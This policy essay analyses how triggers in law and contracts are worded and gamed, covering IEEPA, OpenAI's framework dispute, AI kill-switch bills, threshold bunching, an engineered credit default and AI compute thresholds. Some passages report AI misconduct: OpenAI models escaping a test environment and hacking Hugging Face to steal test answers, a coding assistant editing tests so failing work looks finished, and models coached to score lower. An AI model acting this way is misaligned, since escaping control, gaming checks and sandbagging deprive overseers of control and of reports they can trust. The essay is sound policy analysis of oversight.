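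The ruling therefore limited the action without narrowing the trigger. The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an unusual and extraordinary threat, although the United States had run a deficit every year since the 1970s. A president can still declare an emergency over a long-standing problem and use the powers that IEEPA does grant. With an emergency power over AI, a court may likewise accept a very loose finding that an emergency exists and still strike down the response if the statute doesn't clearly name it.

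On the day of the ruling, Trump turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which does mention import surcharges. Its trigger, "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, is also loose. But the surcharge cannot exceed 15%, and it expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it, so a false trigger can do less damage than one under IEEPA.

Presidents have read IEEPA's trigger broadly because it permits something they want to do. When a vague trigger imposes a duty instead, the party that would have to act has a reason to read it narrowly, and tends to do so.

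### OpenAI's dispute over its own framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of if-then commitments that attach safeguards to "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the full definition of High, but could not rule it out.

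The dispute was over what that classification required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company argued the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cyber capability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked.

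In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the release, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone was enough to meet the trigger. It promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

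OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of long tasks would struggle to copy itself out of the company or sabotage months of research. But the reading adds a second condition to a trigger that had one, and OpenAI announced it in the same document where it reported that the first had been met. As with the pandemic bonds, requiring more than one condition makes missed triggers more likely.

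The added condition was also much harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same document reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The center's experts were using the model, so this doesn't show how well it would have worked alone, but it is at least a reason for doubt.

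OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. For hacking, it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule the capability out. For autonomy, a spokesperson cited proxy tests in which the model "did not demonstrate" the capability, along with the judgement of internal experts. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might well have had to apply the disputed safeguards even on its own reading. A trigger needs to state how much proof each condition requires and who has to provide it. Otherwise the party applying the trigger can choose a different standard for each condition.

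The dispute mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Under this kind of law, a company writes the condition that later binds it, so it has a reason to write vaguely. A partial remedy in contract law is to read unclear wording against the party that drafted it. This rule would have favoured the Midas Project here, and it would give companies a reason to settle ambiguities before a release.

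Five months later, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an internal test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days, which made it much harder to argue that OpenAI's models lacked long-range autonomy.

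The incident also started a new dispute over whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, at which the company had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Several experts thought the models had done so. The head of the Midas Project agreed but conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold might require more severe flaws than the ones the models had used. Only OpenAI had the power to decide the question. It said it was conducting a review and did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

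California's law did not apply to the incident either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI later proposed extending the law to conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording is clear enough to bind, but it matches what happened to Hugging Face so closely that it could miss the next incident, which may not involve confidential information.

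### Two ways to word a shutdown power

Two proposals from 2026 would let the US government stop a dangerous AI model, under almost opposite conditions. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, with Republican Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. Anthropic circulated the other proposal privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that proposal's main conditions.

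| | Lieu's bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | A "covered incident" has occurred | There is a foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Severity | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or no minimum if the model resists shutdown, hides from monitoring or escapes control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Cause | Conduct of the AI system, or interference with a lawful shutdown | A bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control |
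| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| If the company objects | The order stays in force | The court must be persuaded before it blocks anything |

Lieu's condition is met only after an event has "occurred". If testers find that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, nothing has occurred yet, and the bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion has a good purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown order every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. But it means the emergency power does not cover a danger that only tests have revealed.

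Anthropic's condition covers harm that has not yet happened, so test results could support a petition. It is much less useful against a small incident that gives warning of a larger one. A model that escaped and did little damage would meet the condition only if the government could show that harm above the threshold was also foreseeable and imminent.

The Hugging Face attack came nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so under Anthropic's draft it could have been evidence of a later risk but would not have been enough by itself. Under Lieu's bill the amount of damage would not have mattered, because the models had pursued an unintended goal. But the bill has an exclusion for testing, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". The company could argue that the whole event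 was part of structured testing. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the models reached the internet. The government's reading seems better, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so its meaning might have to be settled during an emergency.

The bill came out days after the attack became news, but its text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part. So the drafters may not have had the chance to consider whether their exclusion covered the attack. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a model leaves its test environment would remove most of the doubt.

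Elsewhere, Lieu's wording is too broad. The bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives examples, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism, but introduces them with "including", so they do not limit the definition. A coding assistant that edits a failing program's tests to make the program look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Read literally, the condition could be met somewhere every day, and the real restraints would be the Secretary's judgement and the requirement that any order be "proportionate". The Secretary would then be in much the same position as a president using IEEPA.

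Anthropic has reason to worry about that kind of discretion. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to order the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to prove its case to a judge.

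Critics thought the draft went too far the other way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin objected that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who followed those instructions closely would weigh the harm from a false trigger but could overlook the harm from a missed one.

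Anthropic's earlier policy framework used a looser test, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft is much narrower because it requires the harm to be imminent. Suppose a harm two weeks away counts as imminent. If an evaluator takes the 72 hours the draft allows to report the risk, the Commerce Department takes a week to prepare its case, and the court takes ten days to rule, the order will come six days after the harm, even though the condition was met.

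Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by comparing it with the way courts deal with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him and replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. But the workplace law defines imminence better than a fixed number of days would. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it. If ordinary enforcement would take six months, a danger four months away already counts. This definition suits an emergency power, which is needed when ordinary enforcement would be too slow.

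Cimino also conceded that the standard must not be so strict that the government could never use the power in a real emergency, and that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were meanwhile considering a power to block models "judged unsafe", subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had not published a text, and with wording that open, whether a model was blocked would depend almost entirely on who judged it.

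Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. This is easier to justify when the order is short. In the earlier example, where the loss was $100 billion and a needless delay cost $5 billion, the threshold was 4.8%. If that delay lasted 100 days, a ten-day halt would cost $500 million and be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.5%. Lieu's bill lets the government act first but sets no expiry date for its orders. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails, and the company must go to a federal appeals court while the order remains in force.

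## Gaming a trigger by staying just below it

Precise wording leaves less to argue about, but it also lets anyone the action would hurt work out exactly where to stop. If a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees, a firm can stop hiring at 49 and pay its existing staff overtime, without breaking the law and possibly without lying to anyone.

### Who drops below the line

Suppose a rule imposes a burden B on everyone whose measured level is above a threshold T. An actor whose natural level x is higher than T can come down to T at a cost of k(x − T)²/2. The cost grows with the square of the distance because the first reductions are the easiest to find, and k stands for how expensive reductions are in general. Coming down is worthwhile if it costs less than the burden:

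k(x − T)²/2 < B, which rearranges to x < T + √(2B/k).

If B is 8 and k is 4, the square root is 2, so everyone within 2 units above the line drops to it. An actor 1 unit above loses 2 by dropping but avoids a burden of 8. An actor 3 units above would lose 18, so it accepts the burden, and the trigger still catches the extreme cases.

A heavier burden widens the band of actors who escape, but slowly. Quadrupling the burden to B = 32 only doubles the band, to 4 units. A proxy that is cheap to alter can widen it much more. Closing a production line is expensive, but changing a figure on a form may cost almost nothing. At the original burden, if k falls from 4 to 0.04, the band grows from 2 units to 20.

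Drafters who expect this can set a lower threshold. If the new threshold is 2 units below the original, an actor just above the original would have to spend more than 8 to get under the new one, so it doesn't move and the trigger catches it. But actors between the two thresholds, whom the drafters never meant to burden, now spend up to 8 each to get below the new one.

### How economists measure avoidance

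If many actors lower their numbers to stay under a threshold, there should be unusually many of them just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call the excess bunching. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed a way to measure it using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which jumped at each bracket's cutoff. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, calls such a jump a notch, because a small change in behaviour causes an abrupt change in tax.

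Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into bins 100 rupees wide and counted the people in each bin. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near a cutoff, and used the curve to estimate how many people would have been in those bins without the notch. If the curve predicts 1,000 people just below the cutoff and the records contain 1,600, the bunching is 600 people.

A notch also creates a range of incomes that nobody should choose, because they could work less and take home more. Suppose the tax rate on all income rises from 5% to 7.5% for people earning above 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 475,000, while someone who earns 510,000 keeps only 471,750. The range extends to about 513,500 rupees. Anyone still in it either hasn't noticed the threshold or has found it too much trouble to adjust their income.

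Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below the cutoffs, but about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in those ranges just above the cutoffs stayed where they were. Without this inertia, they calculate, bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. People who had filed before were less likely to make the mistake of staying just above a cutoff. A trigger can therefore seem hard to game in its first years because few people have learned where the threshold is. This ignorance is less likely to protect a trigger aimed at a handful of large companies with good lawyers.

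### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and meet several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the threshold to estimate what these duties cost. Its tax data cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year from 1995 to 2007 and include each firm's own statement of its average headcount.

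The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. The French tax data instead showed a spike at 49 employees, a shortage of firms just above that, and a lower curve at larger sizes. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size. In the model that Garicano and colleagues fitted to the data, a firm either stops at 49 or grows to about 59, because the extra output at the sizes in between doesn't make up for the burden.

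They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 1.3% of GDP if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost, and 3.4% if wages were rigid and the cost led to unemployment. Avoidance accounts for only part of these losses. With flexible wages, the output lost because firms were the wrong size was only 0.02% of GDP, and nearly all the rest was the cost of complying. A different model of the same threshold, in Gourio and Roys's *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (2012), implies that removing it would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%.

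Many of the firms in the spike at 49 employees may not have had 49 employees. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify because firms pay social security contributions on every employee, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were much more likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, which honest confusion about how to count would not explain.

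Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, given the fines and prison sentences for lying to the authorities. They also tried payroll data, where they found a weaker jump, and argued that their cost estimate still held because it relied mainly on the lower curve above 50. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that a wrong headcount on the tax form carries no tax penalty, and that inspectors have little reason to check it. Their evidence on the spike itself is better. They also found that firms under-reporting their size went on to grow about as fast as the others, which makes it harder to blame the threshold for holding firms back.

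The false figure affected whether firms had a works council. The legal duty to have one depended on a firm's actual full-time-equivalent workforce, but the share of firms with a council hardly changed when that number passed 50. The share jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 50. Unions and employees could usually look up only the declared number, so it became the trigger in practice. For many firms, k in the model was the cost of reporting a smaller workforce, which the drafters had mistaken for the cost of employing fewer people.

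### Setting off a trigger on purpose

When a trigger releases money, someone may want to meet its condition even though the danger it was written for is absent. A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. Anyone can buy one, including investors with no loan to protect, and the company is not a party to it. Under the standard terms for North America, a missed payment of $1 million is enough to trigger a payout.

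In 2017 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, bought a large amount of this protection on Hovnanian, an American homebuilder that was struggling to refinance its debts. GSO then offered Hovnanian unusually cheap loans on the condition that it default. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes the terms. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8% notes, and Hovnanian would skip one interest payment to that subsidiary despite having the money to pay it. The payment was $1.04 million, just above the $1 million threshold and far too small to put the company's other debts into default.

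The deal also increased the payout, which depends on how far the price of the company's cheapest bond falls below face value. Hovnanian would issue new notes paying only 5% and not due until 2040, so they would trade at a low price. Solus, a hedge fund, had sold $260.5 million of protection. If the cheapest bond had traded at a hypothetical 60% of face value, Hovnanian's failure to pay itself $1.04 million would have left Solus owing about $104 million.

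Solus had tried to influence the trigger too. It offered Hovnanian cheap financing, with a clause that would have put Hovnanian in default on the new loans if the company triggered the swaps. When Hovnanian chose GSO's offer, Solus sued for market manipulation. In January 2018 the judge refused to block the deal, without deciding whether it was manipulative. She found that money could compensate Solus later and that the industry could change its own definitions.

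On 1 May, Hovnanian paid its other noteholders and withheld the $1.04 million (Hovnanian Enterprises' *Form 8-K* (2018)). It had 30 days to pay before this became a full default. On 30 May, the parties settled (Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018)). Hovnanian made the payment and kept its financing, and Solus dropped the suit. The settlement waived the promise to default, so the swaps never paid out (Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020)).

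A higher threshold would have made the scheme harder. At $10 million, the subsidiary would have needed $250 million of the 8% notes, more than the $185 million that GSO and other holders could exchange in the deal. But a higher threshold would also miss small defaults by companies in real trouble, and the industry changed the definition instead.

The *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* from ISDA, the trade association that writes the standard swap terms, lets parties add a "Credit Deterioration Requirement". Under this requirement, a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or finances. A committee of market participants decides whether it does, using a list of signs. Hovnanian's plan had at least five of the six signs of an engineered default, including an agreement made to benefit a swap buyer, enough money to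 make the payment, and debt held by an affiliate. A second change reduces the swap payout based on bonds that a company issues well below face value.

The new wording is less clear. A former head of ISDA, testifying for Solus, had said that the market needed the certainty of a bright-line rule, and that banning engineered defaults would require inquiring into the company's intent. ISDA's test is based on the company's finances, though its list of signs also brings in intent. Mondaq's *ISDA's CDS Consultation* (2019) expected the change to reduce engineered defaults while adding "discretion, subjectivity, and uncertainty". ISDA concedes that nobody can define such defaults exhaustively, and that the requirement might exclude some missed payments that weren't engineered.

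### Advancing in small steps

A company can stay below a set threshold by stopping at 49 employees, but in a conflict between states, an adversary can also move the threshold by taking steps too small to be worth a fight. This is called "salami tactics", a term usually credited to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader, for how his party removed its rivals slice by slice in the 1940s. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied deterrence, explained the method in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

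A challenger who takes small slices, each below the trigger, has the advantage because no single slice is worth a response. Suppose the defender loses 8 with each slice and would lose 50 by responding. After seven slices the defender has lost 56, more than by responding at the start. If a response cannot recover the earlier slices, the defender faces the same choice each time and gives way again. The defender does better by treating the first slice as the start of a series, but has to be fairly sure that more will follow.

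In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 on which a state seized territory this way, leaving its opponent to choose between escalating and accepting the loss. Public threats persuaded a state to hand over territory only 13 times. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) adds that states now tend to seize small areas and then try to avoid war, often choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. An invader that takes ungarrisoned land can avoid killing soldiers, and killing soldiers is often the act most likely to bring a military response.

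These counts show where adversaries look for gaps, but they don't show that red lines usually fail, because they leave out the ones that worked so well that nobody tested them. Altman writes that adversaries exploit red lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. His main case in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) is the Berlin blockade. An attack on the Western garrisons in Berlin would probably have meant war, so in June 1948 the Soviet Union instead closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city. The Western powers could not reopen them without risking a fight, so they flew supplies in. The Soviets could then stop the flights only by shooting. They did not shoot, and they lifted the blockade in May 1949.

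Schelling advised drawing lines where there is a natural break. "No gas" is easier to defend than "some gas", because people can always argue that a limit on the amount should be slightly higher. This advice helps drafters when the danger comes in distinct kinds, but it is less help with headcounts or pressure readings, where 50 is hardly different from 51.

### When staying below the line is the purpose

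Some of this behaviour is compliance. A factory that cuts its emissions to slightly below the legal limit has done what the legislature wanted, and so has a driver who slows to just under the speed limit. If the proxy tracks the danger closely, an actor who drops from above the threshold to just below it has reduced the danger, and a cluster of cases there is evidence that the rule works. Even in Berlin, both sides stopped short of open fighting, which was what each most wanted to prevent.

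So drafters can't tell from a pile-up alone whether a trigger has failed. They have to find out whether the danger fell along with the proxy, which is sometimes possible. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, and estimated that about two-thirds of the response by Pakistani wage earners was a real change in earnings. In France, the payroll data suggest that most of the change at the threshold was on paper. For an AI developer, training a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold helps only if that model is less dangerous, and coaching a model to score lower on a test probably doesn't help at all.

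The rule's purpose also matters. French legislators wanted works councils and weren't trying to keep firms small, so a firm that really did stop at 49 employees defeated their aim just as much as one that lied about its headcount.

If drafters set a threshold too high, even everyone who complies honestly may settle just below it, at a level that is already dangerous. Because they are clustered there, a small change in conditions could push many of them over at once, when the agency has prepared for only a few.

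### Counter-measures and what they cost

Drafters can make the burden rise gradually. Suppose the burden in the earlier example starts at zero at the threshold and rises by 1 for each unit above it, reaching 8 at 8 units. Coming down by a distance d now saves d and costs 2d², so an actor does best by coming down a quarter of a unit. Only actors within a quarter of a unit above the threshold come down to it, instead of everyone within 2 units.

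There is some evidence that this works. In 2008 Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a tax schedule without the jumps. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared where a jump was removed, and that the changes in marginal rate that replaced it produced no statistically significant bunching. But an actor 2 units above the line now bears a burden of 2 instead of 8, which is too little if the danger there calls for full precautions. An agency can also require more frequent inspections as a firm grows, but some actions, such as evacuating a town, can't be done by degrees. And against salami tactics, a published scale of penalties may simply let an actor work out which violations are worth the penalty.

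Random thresholds can create the same incentive as a gradual burden. Suppose an official draws the threshold by lot, anywhere from T to T + 8, after the actors have chosen their levels. Each extra unit adds a one-in-eight chance of a burden of 8, or an expected burden of 1. An actor who cares only about the average burden will again reduce its level by a quarter of a unit. Schelling recommended something similar in deterrence, a threat that "leaves something to chance". But random thresholds can be unfair. One of two identical companies 4 units above T could bear the whole burden while the other bears none, and a court may well ask for a justification.

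Secrecy has similar problems. People can't prepare for a condition they don't know, outsiders can't check whether an agency has applied it honestly, and the secret may leak to the best-connected firms first. A better compromise is to publish the obligation and keep the inspections unpredictable. In the US, for example, the law on who owes tax is public, but the tax authority keeps secret the formula it uses to score returns for possible audit. French officials could have kept the threshold at 50 and compared declared headcounts with payroll records, as Askenazy and colleagues suggest.

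Measuring over a longer period can make gaming easier. A 2019 French law applies some of the duties only after a firm has been over the threshold for five consecutive years. This spares firms with a brief rush of orders, but a firm that dips below the threshold once every five years may never have to comply.

Counting related acts together helps counter actors who stay below a trigger by splitting up what they do. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* reports that some French firms split into smaller entities, which a rule could counter by adding up all the firms under one owner. Similarly, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, adding together those that they know one person has made on the same day, and it is a crime to break up deposits to avoid the report. But shops that regularly deposited less than $10,000 looked like criminals avoiding the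 report, and the tax authority seized money from some owners who had earned it legally. The authority said in 2014 that it would generally stop doing this, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

Adding up a hostile state's acts is harder, because somebody has to decide which ones belong together. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice held that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack by Iran on the United States.

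The broadest defence is a clause that disregards any arrangement made to get round the rule. Britain has had one for tax since 2013. It applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. It covers schemes that the drafters never imagined, but honest people can't be certain what it forbids. The US Securities and Exchange Commission met this objection in June 2023, when it adopted a rule against manipulating swaps. Its *Statement on the Adoption of Rules 9J-1 and 15fh-4(c)* argued that the rule would help with manufactured defaults and make the existing law more specific. Peirce (2023), a commissioner, called that part of the rule overbroad.

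Such clauses suit taxes and swaps because a court can move the money years later, but there is rarely time in an emergency to prove avoidance before acting. ISDA's definition partly addresses this by letting its committee presume that a missed payment is genuine unless it has evidence to the contrary, which it doesn't have to look for. A public trigger could instead presume avoidance, treating a company that splits a project into parts just under the threshold as having crossed it unless the company shows that it had another reason.

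## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The main laws in Europe and the United States that set special duties for the most powerful AI models identify those models with a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or calculations with decimal numbers). At full speed, an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ of these operations in a week, so 10²⁶ would take about 10,000 A100s a year.

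### Why lawmakers count operations

The case for counting operations starts with scaling laws, the finding that models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way with more training compute. Better prediction usually brings more ability, which can bring more risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds several practical advantages.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and will have done so anyway to work out how many chips to book. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), per token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

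Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer ran, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data. Compute can therefore be verifiable in the contract theorists' sense, unlike a capability that only the developer's engineers have noticed. Training also costs more as compute increases. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a threshold at either number exempts most universities and startups.

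Other measures are often available too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer learns its model's test results only after training, and the model's effect on the public only after release. A law can't easily govern how a company trains a model if the company finds out afterwards that the law applied.

Compute is convenient to use, but it predicts harm only indirectly. It predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts what the model can do, which predicts how much harm it might cause. If each step had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with harm, the correlation between compute and harm would be about 0.5 (0.8³). The 0.8 is invented, but Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

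### What the laws require above the line

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about models above the threshold and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

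The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51(2) of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A small company has the same duties as a large one, because there is no revenue test.

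Officials can override the European threshold in either direction. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results or whether it has at least 10,000 business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it should look at.

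California's SB 53 includes no equivalent power to designate a model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train one. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

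New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has the same compute threshold and, after amendments, a similar revenue test. Illinois has followed with SB 315. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired both states' frameworks, and lists which companies to cover among the choices California makes in implementing its law.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override much of this. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It reached the House on 23 July 2026 and went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would ban separate state duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this ban targets. In August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee vote and for new language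 on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and sorts the developers above it by revenue and AI spending. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones must also hire a licensed outside body to assess whether their precautions are good enough. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research would spare smaller innovators.

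| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company test for the heavier duties | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; for the top tier, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Training that counts | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic data | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes |
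| Model just under the line | The Commission can designate it | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |

The rules on later training matter because developers now improve a model many times after its first training run. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), and 2 × 10²⁵ on another round a few months later. None of the three reaches 10²⁶, but they total 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the updated model is a frontier model in California though the previous version was not.

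### How the proxy drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴.

By then the model is far below both the European and American thresholds. The training compute needed for a given capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in only about 15 months. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead, that fall would take about 25 months, so even a large error in the estimate affects when a model with that capability drops below the thresholds more than whether it does.

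The Bank of England's unemployment threshold had the same fault, except that it was met too early, whereas a fixed compute threshold is met too late. Heim and Koessler expected the change to be gradual. They reasonably distinguished it from evasion, since a developer that finds a better training method is making ordinary technical progress, but the trigger misses the model either way.

For a long time, the growth of training compute was a good reason not to worry too much about models falling below the threshold. The compute used for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so the best models would keep moving further above it. Only older capabilities would fall below, as other companies learned to reproduce the previous year's leading models with less compute. Those capabilities can still be dangerous. If a model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon,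 the tenth company to build such a model may be more careless than the first. But the danger would have appeared first in the leading companies' models, which were above the threshold and which regulators were already watching.

### Leading models below 10²⁶

That reassurance weakened on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The article is mainly about pretraining loss as another possible measure, but it also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

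The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quoted the article as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. It also noted that Anthropic had confirmed that its figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Counting later training, as the rule requires, therefore does not bring these models above the threshold.

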